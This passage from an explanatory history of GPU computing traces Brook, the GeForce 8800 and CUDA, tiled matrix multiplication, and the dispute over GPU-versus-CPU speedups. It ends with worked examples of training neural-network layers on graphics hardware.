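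Thompson and colleagues ended their paper with requests to chip makers, including faster transfers, better precision, logical operations such as AND, and a compiler. They most wanted vertex programs to be able to pass information to one another. The GPU cleared its registers before each vertex, so the CPU had to handle tasks such as checking whether a list contained the number 42. They recognized that sharing registers would force the chip's parallel vertex units to wait for each other. They argued that such changes might bring manufacturers a larger market, and that within a few years biotech companies might fill their server rooms with cheap PCs chosen for their video cards.

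### Working around the pixel program

Floating-point pixel programs solved the worst of the precision problem, and researchers switched to them. Harris prefers them to vertex programs because a GeForce 6800 Ultra had 16 pixel processors and only six vertex processors, and because the output of a pixel program went almost directly to memory, where the next pass could use it.

The advertised speeds of graphics processors were tempting. Buck and Purcell's *A Toolkit for Computation on GPUs* put the GeForce FX 5900 Ultra at over 20 billion multiplications a second, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 6 billion for a 3 GHz Pentium 4. But a pixel program could still write only to its own pixel, so although it could gather data, it could not scatter it, meaning write to an address of its choice. Most sorting methods rely on scattering to move each element to where it belongs.

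Buck and Purcell got around this with bitonic merge sort, a method from 1968 in which the positions to compare in each round do not depend on the data. Suppose the left position of a pair holds 7 and the right one holds 3. The program at the left pixel reads both numbers and keeps the smaller, and the program at the right pixel reads both and keeps the larger. The numbers swap places without either program writing outside its own pixel. However, this method does every comparison twice and needs many passes. Sorting n elements takes log n × (log n + 1) / 2 passes, with logarithms to base 2, or 210 passes for about a million elements. The pixel program therefore runs some 220 million times, while a good CPU method needs roughly n log n steps, or about 20 million. Buck and Purcell conceded that CPUs would often sort faster.

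Adding up an array or finding its largest value also took several passes, since no pixel program could read the others' results. Programmers usually drew a rectangle half as wide and half as high as the texture, with each pixel combining four elements, and repeated this until one pixel remained. A texture of 1,024 by 1,024 takes ten passes. The CPU could have computed the sum itself, but only after fetching the whole texture from the GPU. According to Buck and Purcell, the connection between the two chips carried data to the GPU eight times as fast as it carried data back, because games rarely need to read an image back. The slow transfer could cancel out all the time saved by using the GPU.

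Programmers also had no integers, so they used floating-point numbers for addresses. ATI's 24-bit format could represent whole numbers exactly only up to 131,072. A texture of 1,024 by 1,024 has more than a million elements, so a program on an ATI card could not reliably number them from first to last and had to track rows and columns separately.

### Brook

Buck, Hanrahan and others at Stanford wanted to spare programmers all this. Their language, Brook, added two ideas to C. A stream is a collection of data elements that a program can process in parallel, and a kernel is a function that runs on every element of its input streams. In Brook, the four-element example becomes:

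```
kernel void axpy(float a, float x<>, float y<>,
                 out float r<>) {
    r = y + a * x;
}

float x<4>, y<4>, r<4>;
streamRead(x, xdata);
streamRead(y, ydata);
axpy(0.5, x, y, r);
streamWrite(r, result);
```

The angle brackets mark a stream. The two streamRead lines copy ordinary arrays into streams, the call to axpy runs the kernel four times, and streamWrite copies the answer out. Stanford's *Brook Language* explains that the streams become regions of texture memory and the kernel becomes a pixel program, so the textures and the rectangle are still there, but hidden from the programmer. Brook also had a special kind of function for sums, maximums and similar calculations, so the programmer didn't have to draw the series of shrinking rectangles.

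The compiler also hid the differences between manufacturers. Stanford's *BRT*, the documentation for the software that ran Brook programs, shows that the compiler stored several versions of every kernel, including one for Nvidia's interface, one for Microsoft's and one for an ordinary CPU.

Brook exposed the hardware's limits to the programmer. A kernel could not change its inputs or reach the program's general memory. Any operation that combined many elements into one value had to give the same result in any order, because the programmer could not know which elements the GPU would combine first. Subtraction fails this test, since ((8 − 4) − 2) − 1 is 1 but (8 − 4) − (2 − 1) is 3, and the compiler didn't necessarily catch the mistake. Under these rules, programmers had to write code that a parallel chip could run well. According to Stanford's *BrookGPU*, this was part of the purpose, since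 the right description of the hardware would help programmers write efficient applications and give chip designers an interface they could optimize for.

Brook began outside graphics hardware. Its GPU version implemented part of a larger specification published on the website of Merrimac, a Stanford project to design a supercomputer made of stream processors. So the ideas came at least partly from supercomputing, and the GPU happened to be a cheap machine that suited them. In a workshop talk, *Stream Programming Environments*, Hanrahan (2004) described the GPU as a $50 parallel computer that came with every PC. He listed ATI and Nvidia among his funders, along with two US government agencies, so the manufacturers were at least paying attention by then.

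*Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) reports tests of the system on five applications: SAXPY, matrix-vector multiplication, a method for separating the regions of an image, the Fourier transform (which splits a signal into frequencies) and ray tracing (which follows the paths of light through a scene). The Brook programs ran about as fast as handwritten GPU code and up to seven times faster than the CPU versions. The CPU code was much harder to beat than in Thompson's tests. According to Hanrahan, it included Intel's own mathematical library and a ray tracer that used the Pentium's vector instructions.

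Larger gains followed on problems that suited the chips well. In a 2007 talk, Hanrahan reported that the molecular simulations of Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to study proteins, ran 40 times faster through Brook on an ATI X1900 than on a 3 GHz Pentium 4. Some of the speedup came from the card being much newer than the CPU. The simulations also have high arithmetic intensity, because calculating the force between two atoms takes many operations once their positions are on the chip.

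### Why matrix multiplication ran poorly

Multiplying two large matrices ought to have been another such problem. It is regular and parallel, and it uses every input number many times. Fatahalian, Sugerman and Hanrahan (2004), in *Understanding the Efficiency of GPU Algorithms for Matrix-Matrix Multiplication*, studied it closely and were surprised by the result. They compared four graphics cards with a 3 GHz Pentium 4 running ATLAS, a library that adapts its calculations to the CPU's caches. The matrices were 1,024 by 1,024, so each product took about 2.1 billion multiplications and additions. Speeds in this table are in billions of operations a second (GFLOPS), and the cache is the one closest to the arithmetic units:

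| Chip | Peak speed (GFLOPS) | Speed achieved | Share of peak | Cache bandwidth (GB/s) | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 | 12 | 7.78 | 65% | 44 | 62% |
| GeForce FX 5900 Ultra | 40.0 | 3.01 | 7.5% | 11.4 | 80% |
| Radeon 9800 XT | 26.1 | 4.83 | 18.5% | 12.2 | 99% |
| GeForce 6800 Ultra | 53.4 | 9.25 | 17.3% | 20.6 | 91% |
| Radeon X800 XT (prerelease) | 63.7 | 11.40 | 17.9% | 28.4 | 97% |

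The two newest cards finished before the Pentium, the faster one by almost half, and the two older cards finished after it. But the newest cards' peak speeds were four to five times higher than the Pentium's, and no card used even a fifth of its arithmetic capacity.

The last two columns show why. A floating-point number takes up 4 bytes, so the GeForce 6800's cache could deliver about 5 billion numbers a second to units capable of 53 billion operations a second. Those units would stay busy only if the program did about ten operations with every number it fetched. The Pentium's cache could deliver 11 billion numbers a second to units capable of 12 billion operations, so one operation per number was nearly enough to keep them busy.

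A matrix program for these GPUs could not get close to ten operations per number. A texture cell holds four numbers, so a program can store a 2×2 block of the matrix in each cell. Multiplying two such blocks takes eight multiplications and eight additions on eight numbers, or two operations per number. At that rate, the GeForce 6800 can use at most about 19% of its arithmetic capacity, and Fatahalian and colleagues measured 17.3%. The Pentium did even fewer operations for each number it read from its cache, about 1.1, but it was more efficient because its cache was much faster relative to its arithmetic.

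In principle, bigger blocks would help. With 4×4 blocks, each number takes part in four operations, but the program has to keep 16 running totals in registers beside the arithmetic units and write out 16 results. Many GPUs of the time limited a pixel program to four output numbers, and the highest limit was about 16. Using more registers for each pixel also meant that the GPU could keep fewer pixels in progress at once.

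Hall, Carr and Hart had already analysed techniques for large matrix products in *Cache and bandwidth aware matrix multiplication on the GPU* (2003). In *A Memory Model for Scientific Algorithms on Graphics Processors* (2006), Govindaraju, Larsen and colleagues modelled how scientific programs use the GPU's small texture caches and improved the performance of nested loops. Such methods help when a program keeps missing the cache and has to go to main memory. In the 2004 tests, however, the bottleneck was between the cache and the arithmetic units, where most of the programs were already using over 90% of the bandwidth. Better code could gain very little more, so any large improvement had to come from different hardware. Hanrahan's slides described this as an "Architectural problem, not programming model problem". Fatahalian and colleagues expected the same problem with any calculation that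 repeatedly reuses its inputs.

The design suited graphics. Hanrahan estimated that drawing a fragment took 300 to 1,000 simple operations for about 10 bytes of data, so most games would have gained little from a faster cache. SAXPY and matrix-vector multiplication didn't suffer much either, because they use nearly all their numbers only once. The CPU's excellent cache therefore helped it little, and speed depended mostly on main memory. The newer GPUs had an advantage there, although a smaller one than their specifications implied. The 5900 Ultra had a theoretical memory bandwidth of 25.3 GB a second, but the Stanford group measured 4.1 when a program read its data in sequence. The two newer cards reached 8.4 and 15.6, compared with the Pentium's theoretical limit of about 6.

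By 2004, GPUs were general-purpose in principle, at least for work that programmers could divide into independent pieces. The same chips that drew games could sort lists, trace rays and multiply matrices, although the CPU had to direct every pass. They did only some of this work efficiently, and a chip's peak speed was not enough to predict which. General use was even further off. People had downloaded Brook over 6,300 times in its first eight months, a respectable number for a research language, but games and media still drove the market for the chips. Faster access to nearby data would take up space on every chip sold, and few buyers needed to multiply matrices. Nvidia, which Buck joined, nevertheless included memory for this purpose in the GeForce 8800 in 2006.

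## GeForce 8800 and CUDA

The GeForce 8800, which Nvidia introduced in November 2006, was the company's first chip to run vertex and pixel programs on the same processors, and the first that people could program in C without drawing anything. Nvidia called the new hardware design Tesla and the software for programming it CUDA. *NVIDIA Tesla* (Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues, 2008), by four of the company's engineers, explains the design and gives mostly game-related reasons for merging the processors.

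### One processor for vertices and pixels

At first, vertex processors needed precise arithmetic and quick results, while pixel processors needed to tolerate long waits for textures and could use less precise arithmetic. As game developers demanded more of both, each gained abilities the other already had. By the mid-2000s, Nvidia was paying to develop two complicated processors that did nearly the same things.

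It was also hard to decide how many vertex and pixel processors to put on a chip. GPUs typically had about three pixel processors for every vertex processor, but the right ratio depends on the size of the triangles. Suppose a chip has 8 vertex processors and 24 pixel processors, and each does one unit of work per round. A scene with large triangles might need 32 units of vertex work and 288 of pixel work. The vertex processors finish in 4 rounds and then sit idle until the pixel processors finish in round 12. A scene with small triangles might need 160 units of each kind of work. The pixel processors then finish in 7 rounds, while the vertex processors take 20. If all 32 processors can do either job, both scenes take 10 rounds.

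Microsoft's DirectX 10, which Nvidia's engineers had in mind when they selected the graphics features, made the choice even harder by adding the geometry shader, a program that works on a whole triangle and can produce new ones. With a unified design, Nvidia could add this stage without building a third kind of processor, and a single team could concentrate on making one processor fast. Microsoft's Xbox 360 console had already included an early unified GPU in 2005. The drawback of a unified design was that the hardware had to divide its processors among the different kinds of work while a game was running, which Lindholm and his colleagues counted among their more challenging design problems.

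Nvidia's designers made another change for graphics that later helped C programmers. Earlier GPUs worked on four numbers at once, as the vertex engine of 2001 did. But shader programs were getting longer and contained more calculations on single numbers, so keeping even two of the four lanes busy had become difficult. Each core of the GeForce 8800 therefore handled one number at a time. Ordinary programs also contain many single-number calculations, which a compiler could now translate without packing them into groups of four.

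### Threads and warps

The GeForce 8800 had 128 of these cores, in 16 groups of eight called streaming multiprocessors. Each core could do a multiplication and an addition per cycle. A thread is one run of a program on one vertex, pixel or other piece of data, with its own registers and place in the program. Each multiprocessor could keep 768 threads in progress, for a total of 12,288 across the chip.

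The hardware managed threads in groups of 32, called warps after the parallel threads on a loom. It fetched each instruction once for the whole warp, and the eight cores took four cycles to execute it for all 32 threads. Pixels fitted this scheme because GPUs already shaded them in two-by-two squares, and eight squares made a warp.

Each multiprocessor could hold 24 warps and switch between them without delay. Earlier GPUs had worked on other pixels during a texture read, and the hardware could now do this for any kind of program by running another warp while one waited.

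Threads in a warp can take different branches, but the multiprocessor then has to run each branch in turn. Suppose a program runs 30 instructions for a point in the light and 5 for a point in shadow, and a warp has 20 lit points and 12 shadowed ones. The multiprocessor first runs the 30 instructions with the 12 shadowed threads switched off, then the 5 instructions with the other 20 switched off, and after that all 32 continue together. The warp takes 35 instructions to get through the branch, compared with 5 if all its points were in shadow. In the worst case, every thread takes a different path and the multiprocessor has to run them one after another.

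However, different warps do not delay each other. Earlier GPUs processed much larger groups of pixels together, so one unusual pixel could delay many others. For this reason, Lindholm and colleagues called the new chips "dramatically more efficient and flexible" at branching. They compared warps to CPU cache lines, the fixed-size blocks in which a CPU fetches data. A programmer can ignore both and still write a correct program, but has to consider them to make it fast.

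### Hardware for threads that cooperate

The threads in a graphics program do not communicate with each other, but many other calculations require threads that do. The GeForce 8800 provided the communication and logical operations that Thompson, Hahn and Oskin had requested in 2002, along with proper integers.

Programs on the GeForce 8800 could also read and write memory at any byte address, as C programs need to. A thread could now choose where to write its result, which removed the restriction that had forced Buck and Purcell to sort with a roundabout method. Programmers still had a good reason to keep their data in order, because the hardware combined requests from the threads of a warp into a few larger transfers when they used nearby addresses.

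Each multiprocessor had 16 kilobytes of shared memory, which was close to the cores and much faster than the graphics card's main memory. Threads running on the same multiprocessor could share results through it. To avoid reading results too early, they used a barrier, an instruction at which each thread stops until all the threads in its group have reached it. Everything the threads wrote before the barrier is then visible to the whole group.

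### The same calculation in CUDA

CUDA adds a few keywords to C and C++. The programmer writes a kernel for a single thread, then chooses how many threads to start and how to divide them into blocks. A block is a group of up to 512 threads that run on one multiprocessor and can use shared memory and barriers together. The calculation y = y + a·x, which took two textures and a rectangle in 2005, looks like this:

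```
__global__ void saxpy(int n, float a, float *x, float *y)
{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n)
        y[i] = y[i] + a * x[i];
}

saxpy<<<(n + 255) / 256, 256>>>(n, 0.5f, x, y);
```

The keyword `__global__` marks a function that the CPU can start and the GPU runs. The last line starts it, with the number of blocks and the number of threads per block inside the triple brackets. If the arrays have 1,000 elements, the division rounds down to 4, so the GPU runs 4 blocks of 256 threads. Thread 10 of block 2 computes i = 2×256 + 10 = 522 and updates that element. Of the 1,024 threads, the last 24 fail the test i < n and do nothing. With the four-element arrays from before, one block starts, four of its threads produce 6, 12, 18 and 24, and the other 252 do nothing.

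The kernel stores its results in y, so it needs no third array. It does the arithmetic with the same line of code as the CPU's loop. In *Scalable Parallel Programming with CUDA* (ACM Queue, 2008), Nickolls, Ian Buck and two colleagues pointed out that this pattern is common. Whenever the iterations of a loop do not depend on each other, each one can become a thread. The CPU still has to reserve space in the GPU's memory and copy the arrays there and back, which takes a few more lines.

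Summing an array shows what the barriers are for. A GPU used to need ten drawing passes to sum a texture of 1,024 by 1,024. In CUDA, a block of 512 threads loads 512 numbers into shared memory. Half of the threads each add a pair, the threads all wait at a barrier, then a quarter of the threads add the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left after nine steps. One kernel launch thus reduces about a million numbers to 2,048 partial sums. A second launch can combine these, or, on slightly later chips, each block can add its sum to a running total in main memory with an instruction that no other thread can interrupt.

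Blocks were not allowed to wait for each other, because the hardware had to be able to run them in any order, including one at a time. This let the same compiled program run on a small GPU with one multiprocessor and a large one with 16. Kernels also could not start other kernels or call themselves recursively, since recursion would have required memory for each of the thousands of threads to keep track of its calls.

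A laboratory that spent a year writing CUDA code could expect to run it on the next GPU, unlike Silicon Graphics' customers, whose code was tied to one generation of chips. Nvidia's compiler translated CUDA programs into PTX, an intermediate instruction set that the company promised to keep stable, and its software then translated the PTX for the particular chip. The vertex programs of 2001 had been portable in much the same way, but CUDA made general programs portable too.

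### Multiplying matrices in tiles

Matrix multiplication performed disappointingly on GPUs in 2004 because they could not bring reused numbers to their arithmetic units quickly enough. Shared memory let programmers work around this limit. The basic method is to divide the matrices into square tiles and have one block of threads calculate each tile of the result.

Take two 4×4 matrices and tiles of 2×2. The top-left tile of the result needs the two tiles along the top of the left matrix and the two tiles down the left side of the right matrix:

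```
| 1  2 |   | 5  6 |   | 1  0 |   | 2  3 |   | 21  25 |
| 3  4 | × | 7  8 | + | 0  1 | × | 4  5 | = | 47  55 |
```

Four threads do this, one for each number in the result. They first copy the two tiles on the left into shared memory, with each thread fetching one number from each tile. After a barrier, the thread for the top-left corner calculates 1×5 + 2×7 = 19 from the shared copies. It fetched only two of these four numbers itself. Once all four threads have finished, they load the next pair of tiles, and the same thread adds 1×2 + 0×4 = 2 to get 21.

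Without sharing, each thread would fetch four numbers from each matrix, so the block would make 32 reads from main memory. With tiles it makes 16. In general, multiplying two n×n matrices takes 2n³ reads if every thread fetches its own numbers, and 2n³/b with tiles of b×b, because b threads use each number that one of them has fetched. The heart of a kernel with 16×16 tiles is short:

```
__shared__ float As[16][16], Bs[16][16];
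float sum = 0;
for (int t = 0; t < n / 16; t++) {
    As[ty][tx] = A[row * n + t * 16 + tx];
    Bs[ty][tx] = B[(t * 16 + ty) * n + col];
    __syncthreads();
    for (int k = 0; k < 16; k++)
        sum += As[ty][k] * Bs[k][tx];
    __syncthreads();
}
C[row * n + col] = sum;
```

tx and ty are the thread's position in the tile, and row and col are its position in the whole result. The barrier is `__syncthreads()`. The call before the inner loop makes sure both tiles are complete. The call after the loop stops fast threads from loading new tiles over numbers that slow threads still need.

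Tiles of 16×16 suit the chip. The fastest version, the GeForce 8800 Ultra, could read 104 gigabytes, or 26 billion numbers, a second from main memory. Its cores could do 384 billion multiplications and additions a second. (Nvidia's figure of 576 billion includes extra multipliers that matrix programs could hardly use.) The cores would stay busy only if the program did about 15 operations for each number it fetched. Without tiles it does one, which limits it to 7% of the cores' capacity. With 16×16 tiles it does 16, so main memory is just about fast enough. For matrices of 1,024 by 1,024, the number of reads falls from 2.1 billion to 134 million. Each block's two tiles take up 2 of the multiprocessor's 16 kilobytes of shared memory, and three blocks of 256 threads exactly fill its limit of 768 threads.

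Shared memory became the next limit. *Benchmarking GPUs to tune dense linear algebra* (2008), by Volkov and Demmel at Berkeley, described a routine up to 60% faster than Nvidia's own. It departed from the accepted guidelines for programming GPUs and treated the chip more like an old vector computer. The usual advice was to run as many threads as possible, but with fewer threads, each can keep more numbers in registers, which are faster than shared memory. Nvidia soon did the same, cutting the number of threads per block from 512 to 64 between two versions of its library, and matrix multiplication on the GeForce 8800's chip sped up from 128 to 204 billion operations a second.

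Intel researchers who later cited Volkov and Demmel's work put its efficiency at about 66% of peak and attributed the shortfall to shared memory access. In 2004 no graphics card had reached 20%. Volkov and Demmel also used the GPU and CPU together to run the standard methods for solving systems of equations, which reached 80–90% of the speed of their matrix multiplication. A GPU could now do some of the most common scientific calculations efficiently, but only if programmers planned where to store each number.

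### Was it really 100 times faster?

Nickolls, Buck and their colleagues reported large early speedups over programs on serial CPUs. A method for reconstructing images from MRI scans ran 263 times faster, simulations of gravity between stars and other bodies 50 to 250 times faster, and molecular simulations 10 to 100 times faster. The GPUs of the time had only several times the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth of a good CPU, so speedups of a hundred times or more are hard to explain by the hardware alone.

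Lee, Kim and colleagues (2010), in *Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth*, looked for the source of the difference. All twelve of them worked for Intel, which sold CPUs. They took 14 highly parallel calculations, tuned most of them for each chip and used the best existing code for the rest. The GPU was Nvidia's GTX 280, a larger successor to the GeForce 8800 with 30 multiprocessors, and the CPU was Intel's four-core Core i7-960. They left out the time spent copying data to and from the GPU, which favoured Nvidia. On average, the GPU was 2.5 times faster.

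This is a geometric mean, the usual average for ratios. The ordinary mean of their results is about 3.6, mostly because of one large value. The individual results are more informative than either:

| Calculation | GPU speed relative to CPU | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collision detection | 15 | The GPU's texture hardware replaces a search with a lookup |
| Edge-preserving image filter | 5.7 | The GPU has circuits for exponentials |
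| y = y + a·x | 5.3 | The GPU has more memory bandwidth |
| Fluid simulation | 5.0 | The GPU has more memory bandwidth |
| Matrix multiplication | 3.9 | The GPU has more arithmetic units |
| Sparse matrix times vector | 1.9 | The CPU's caches hold the vector |
| Sorting | 0.8 | Shared memory is small, so the GPU needs twice as many passes |
| Constraint solver for game physics | 0.5 | The GPU is slow to synchronize all its threads |

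Two of the three largest gains came from features built into GPUs for graphics. Collision detection used the texture units, and the image filter used circuits that shaders needed for functions such as exponentials. General-purpose hardware alone made the GPU about 3 to 5 times as fast as the CPU on calculations that suited it. The GPU was much slower than the CPU on only one task, a physics solver from games, which works through small batches and must finish each before starting the next. A CUDA barrier synchronizes threads only within one block, so the CPU had to launch a new kernel for every batch.

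Lee and colleagues at Intel traced much of the disagreement to slow CPU programs. Other researchers had reported that a fluid simulation ran 114 times faster on a GPU. After the Intel group spread the CPU version over all the cores, rearranged its data and used the CPU's vector instructions, the GPU was only 5 times faster. By then, memory access limited the speed of both chips.

Nvidia replied within days in a blog post by Andy Keane, quoted at length in *Intel: GPUs are only up to 14 times faster than CPUs* (De Maesschalck, 2010). Keane congratulated Intel on announcing that a competitor's chip was up to 14 times faster than its own. He objected that the GTX 280 belonged to the previous generation and believed that Intel had run the GPU code without optimizing it. He also said that hundreds of developers had seen speedups of 100 or more. His complaint about the chip's age is fairer than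 the one about optimization, which does not fit what Lee and colleagues wrote. Their matrix multiplication, for example, came from Nvidia's own library.

In *Considerations When Evaluating Microprocessor Platforms*, Anderson, Catanzaro and colleagues at Berkeley found that the CPU had come to market in October 2009, 16 months after the GPU, and used a newer manufacturing process. They also criticized Lee and colleagues for not describing their data. The speed of multiplying a sparse matrix, which is mostly zeros, depends heavily on how the program stores it. In earlier tests on a single GPU, one storage format had been 35 times faster than another for certain matrices, so someone could get almost any result by choosing the right data.

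Anderson and colleagues argued mainly that the two sides were answering different questions. A chip designer wants to know which hardware is better when both have good software. A medical researcher with an old program that uses one CPU core wants to know how much faster it could run. If the researcher redesigns the method and moves it to a GPU, a speedup of 10 to 100 times is realistic, though better programming on the CPU would also have achieved part of it. Anderson and colleagues asked people to stop presenting such speedups as comparisons between chips.

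In one of their own examples, which separates the two effects, a research team started with a speech recognizer on one CPU core and made it 3.4 times faster on a four-core CPU and 10.5 times faster on a GTX 280, using a different algorithm on each. The GPU was therefore about 3 times faster than the whole CPU, close to Intel's average. Vuduc, Chandramowlishwaran and colleagues, who did not work for Intel, tuned three scientific calculations with equal care on both kinds of chip. In *On the Limits of GPU Acceleration*, they likewise threw what they called a "wet blanket" on the excitement.

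Even these modest figures can be too high once the time to move data is counted. In *Where is the Data?*, Gregg and Hazelwood ran eleven calculations on four Nvidia GPUs and found that the total time, including data transfers, could easily be 2 to 50 times longer than the time on the GPU alone. The calculation y = y + a·x took 43 times longer on average, far more than enough to cancel a fivefold advantage. The fastest of the four GPUs did a large sort in 67 milliseconds, but moving the numbers to it took 175. On one image-processing task, it took longer overall than a much weaker card with a better connection to its CPU. Transfers hardly mattered for a program that estimated the prices of financial options, because it copied only 48 kilobytes in total and calculated for a long time.

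Whether to count the transfer depends on what happens before and after it. If one kernel's output is the next kernel's input, the data can stay on the GPU. A long series of calculations on the same data could therefore be a very good use of the chip, even though a single y = y + a·x was a poor one.

### Paying for CUDA before it had customers

Everyone who bought a GeForce 8800 paid for hardware that could simulate molecules, though very few wanted to use it that way. According to Lindholm and colleagues, Nvidia had shipped more than 50 million GPUs with the new design by early 2008, in laptops, desktops and workstations. The company could have limited these features to a special chip for scientists. Including them in every GPU reduced its profit on each sale, but it let any student with a gaming PC try CUDA.

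The hardware for general-purpose computing probably took up little of the chip. The 16 shared memories held 256 kilobytes in total. At the usual six transistors per bit, that is about 12.6 million transistors, or under 2% of the chip's 681 million. Shared memory also buffered graphics data, so Nvidia would have needed some of it anyway. The barriers, new paths to memory and integer instructions took up additional space, but most of the chip would have been there for games regardless.

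Nvidia developed the compiler and programming tools alongside the hardware, then wrote and maintained free libraries for linear algebra and Fourier transforms. It also published example programs for tasks such as option pricing and image filtering. The libraries mattered because few scientists wanted to tune a matrix multiplication themselves. *A Note on Auto-tuning GEMM for GPUs* (Li, Dongarra and Tomov, 2009) says that fast linear algebra "critically depends" on highly optimized basic routines. Nvidia had to keep paying for this software work with each new generation of chips, whether or not scientists bought many of them.

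Nvidia also had to find programmers. According to The Next Platform, the small Stanford group behind Brook had struggled to recruit people who understood both computer graphics and a subject such as molecular dynamics. CUDA removed the need to know graphics, but programmers still had to learn about blocks, barriers and memory. Nvidia's chief scientist, David Kirk, and Professor Wen-mei Hwu began teaching a course on this at the University of Illinois in 2007. Others soon produced their own teaching material. A tutorial from NCSA, the university's supercomputing centre, took its main example, a matrix multiplication, from an article by an engineer at an independent compiler company.

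Nvidia was betting on demand that did not exist yet. ATI saw the same opportunity and announced plans for what it called stream computing on 29 September 2006, before Nvidia made its own plans public, according to GfxSpeak's *2007: ATI, NVIDIA Reach for High Performance Computing Status*. Both companies had scientists in mind as customers, and neural networks played no visible part in their early plans. Nvidia did not release cuDNN, its library for neural networks, until 2014.

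### By-product or design?

One common explanation of how the GPU became general is that Nvidia was trying to draw better pictures and got a parallel computer as a by-product. Lindholm and colleagues come close to this when they write that the generality of a unified processor "opened the door" to a new capability for parallel computing. Hanrahan's view, in his 2008 interview with ACM Queue, was similar. He thought work on real-time graphics had put GPU designers ahead of CPU makers, who had not been interested in parallelism until a few years earlier.

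The other explanation credits government-funded academic research. In a 2026 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Bill Dally and Hanrahan argue that such work on parallel computing, stream processing, shading languages and programmable GPUs "directly led to the development of GPU computing". Dally is the Stanford colleague whose energy figures Hanrahan had cited. Around 2000, his group built Imagine, an experimental stream processor for images, video and similar data. It ran kernels over streams on eight clusters of arithmetic units and kept intermediate results in a large on-chip store to avoid sending them to main memory and back. Merrimac was to apply the same ideas to a supercomputer, but it remained a design.

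Buck and Dally brought these ideas to Nvidia. Buck had adapted Merrimac's language, Brook, to GPUs before he joined the company and worked on CUDA, and Dally became Nvidia's chief scientist in 2009. CUDA's kernels clearly come from this tradition. Its shared memory also resembles Imagine's on-chip store, since the program controls what stays close to the arithmetic units, whereas a CPU's cache manages this automatically.

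Each explanation accounts for different parts of the GeForce 8800. Because of games, the chip had 128 identical cores that could branch, work on single numbers and switch threads during long waits. Games also gave Nvidia a market in which it could sell the chip by the million. Imagine and Merrimac had no such market, and good ideas about streams alone would not have put a parallel processor into 50 million computers.

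But graphics cannot explain the barriers, because graphics threads do not communicate with each other. It also cannot explain byte-addressed loads and stores, which Lindholm and colleagues say they added for computing and for C. Nvidia developed these features together with the CUDA language, so by then the company was designing a general parallel computer, at least in part. Shared memory had one use in graphics and a different one in CUDA.

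"Directly led" may still be too strong. CUDA differed from stream programming in important ways. In Brook, the threads of a kernel could not depend on each other at all, and Nickolls, Buck and their colleagues named thread blocks, shared memory and explicit synchronization among the differences. Nvidia also had other sources of expertise. Nickolls, who directed its GPU computing architecture, had earlier worked at MasPar, which sold massively parallel computers in the 1990s. Dally and Hanrahan led much of the research they credit, so they have first-hand knowledge of it but also a stake in how much credit it gets.

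*Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*, which Dally co-wrote, gives a third account, in which scientists first found ways to use the early programmable chips and Nvidia then added hardware to meet their needs. Some of that hardware was for double-precision arithmetic, which uses 64 bits per number. Games have little use for it, but the GTX 280 of 2008 could do 78 billion such operations a second. That chip came out only about a year and a half after the GeForce 8800, and scientific users were already influencing what Nvidia built into a product for gamers.

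## Neural networks move to graphics processors

A few researchers were running neural networks on graphics cards by 2004, before CUDA existed. A neural network is a program made of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products to make a new list for the next layer. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the last layer's output is close to the right answer.

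### Training one layer

The calculation below is for a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and therefore six weights. The first matrix holds the weights, with one row for each output. The second holds two training examples, one in each column. Examples that go through the network together are called a batch.

```
| 1  2  0 |   | 1  2 |   | 5  2 |
| 0  1  3 | × | 2  0 | = | 5  3 |
              | 1  1 |
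```

This is the forward pass. A real layer then applies a simple function to every result, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. That function would change nothing here because none of the results are negative.

Suppose the right answers are 4 and 5 for the first example and 2 and 5 for the second. Subtracting them from the results leaves errors of 1 and 0 for the first example and 0 and −2 for the second. The backward pass works out how to change each weight. A weight affects the error in proportion to the input it multiplied, so the program multiplies the error of each output by each input and adds up the products over the batch. That is another matrix multiplication, of the errors by the examples turned on their side:

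```
| 1   0 |   | 1  2  1 |   |  1  2   1 |
| 0  -2 | × | 2  0  1 | = | -4  0  -2 |
```

If the program subtracts a tenth of this result from the weights, they become (0.9, 1.8, −0.1) and (0.4, 1, 3.2). The sum of the squared errors then falls from 5 to 1.61.

When another layer comes before this one, training also requires the errors of that layer's outputs. The program gets them by multiplying the weights, turned on their side, by the errors:

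```
| 1  0 |   | 1   0 |   | 1   0 |
| 2  1 | × | 0  -2 | = | 2  -2 |
| 0  3 |               | 0  -6 |
```

The errors travel backwards through the network in this way, one layer at a time, which is why the method is called back-propagation.

Each of the three multiplications takes 3×2×2 = 12 multiply-adds, or 36 in total. A layer with n inputs, m outputs and a batch of b examples takes 3nmb. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and 128 examples, the total is 384 million multiply-adds, while updating the weights takes only about one million more.

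Batch size greatly affects how many times the chip can use each weight it fetches. With a single example, the forward pass multiplies a matrix by a vector and uses each weight once per fetch. Dally (2015) noted in a tutorial that a batch turns this into a multiplication of two matrices. With 128 examples, the chip can use each weight 128 times per fetch.

*Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs* (Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao, 2011) measured the effect of batching on a speech recognition network with about 29 million weights. An Nvidia Tesla C2070 took 490 milliseconds to process one second of speech one short slice at a time, but 20 milliseconds in batches of 128 slices. On a CPU, batches of eight saved only about a quarter of the time. Batching delays a live speech recognizer, which has to wait for each batch to fill.

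### Networks drawn as rectangles

Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used an ATI Radeon 9700 Pro to find text in pictures. Their network took grey values from a window of 11 by 11 pixels and classified each pixel of the picture as text or not. Each hidden layer, meaning a layer between the input and the final output, had 30 units. They put the weights in one texture and many windows in another, then drew a rectangle over the whole screen so that each pixel program calculated one entry of the product of the two.

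The CPU took 11.7 seconds and the GPU 0.53, which makes the GPU 22 times faster. Creating the textures took 0.47 seconds of the GPU's time, and the matrix multiplication only 0.03. But Oh and Jung named neither the CPU nor the program it ran, so readers can't tell how much of the difference came from the graphics card. They also used the GPU only to run a finished network, not to train one.

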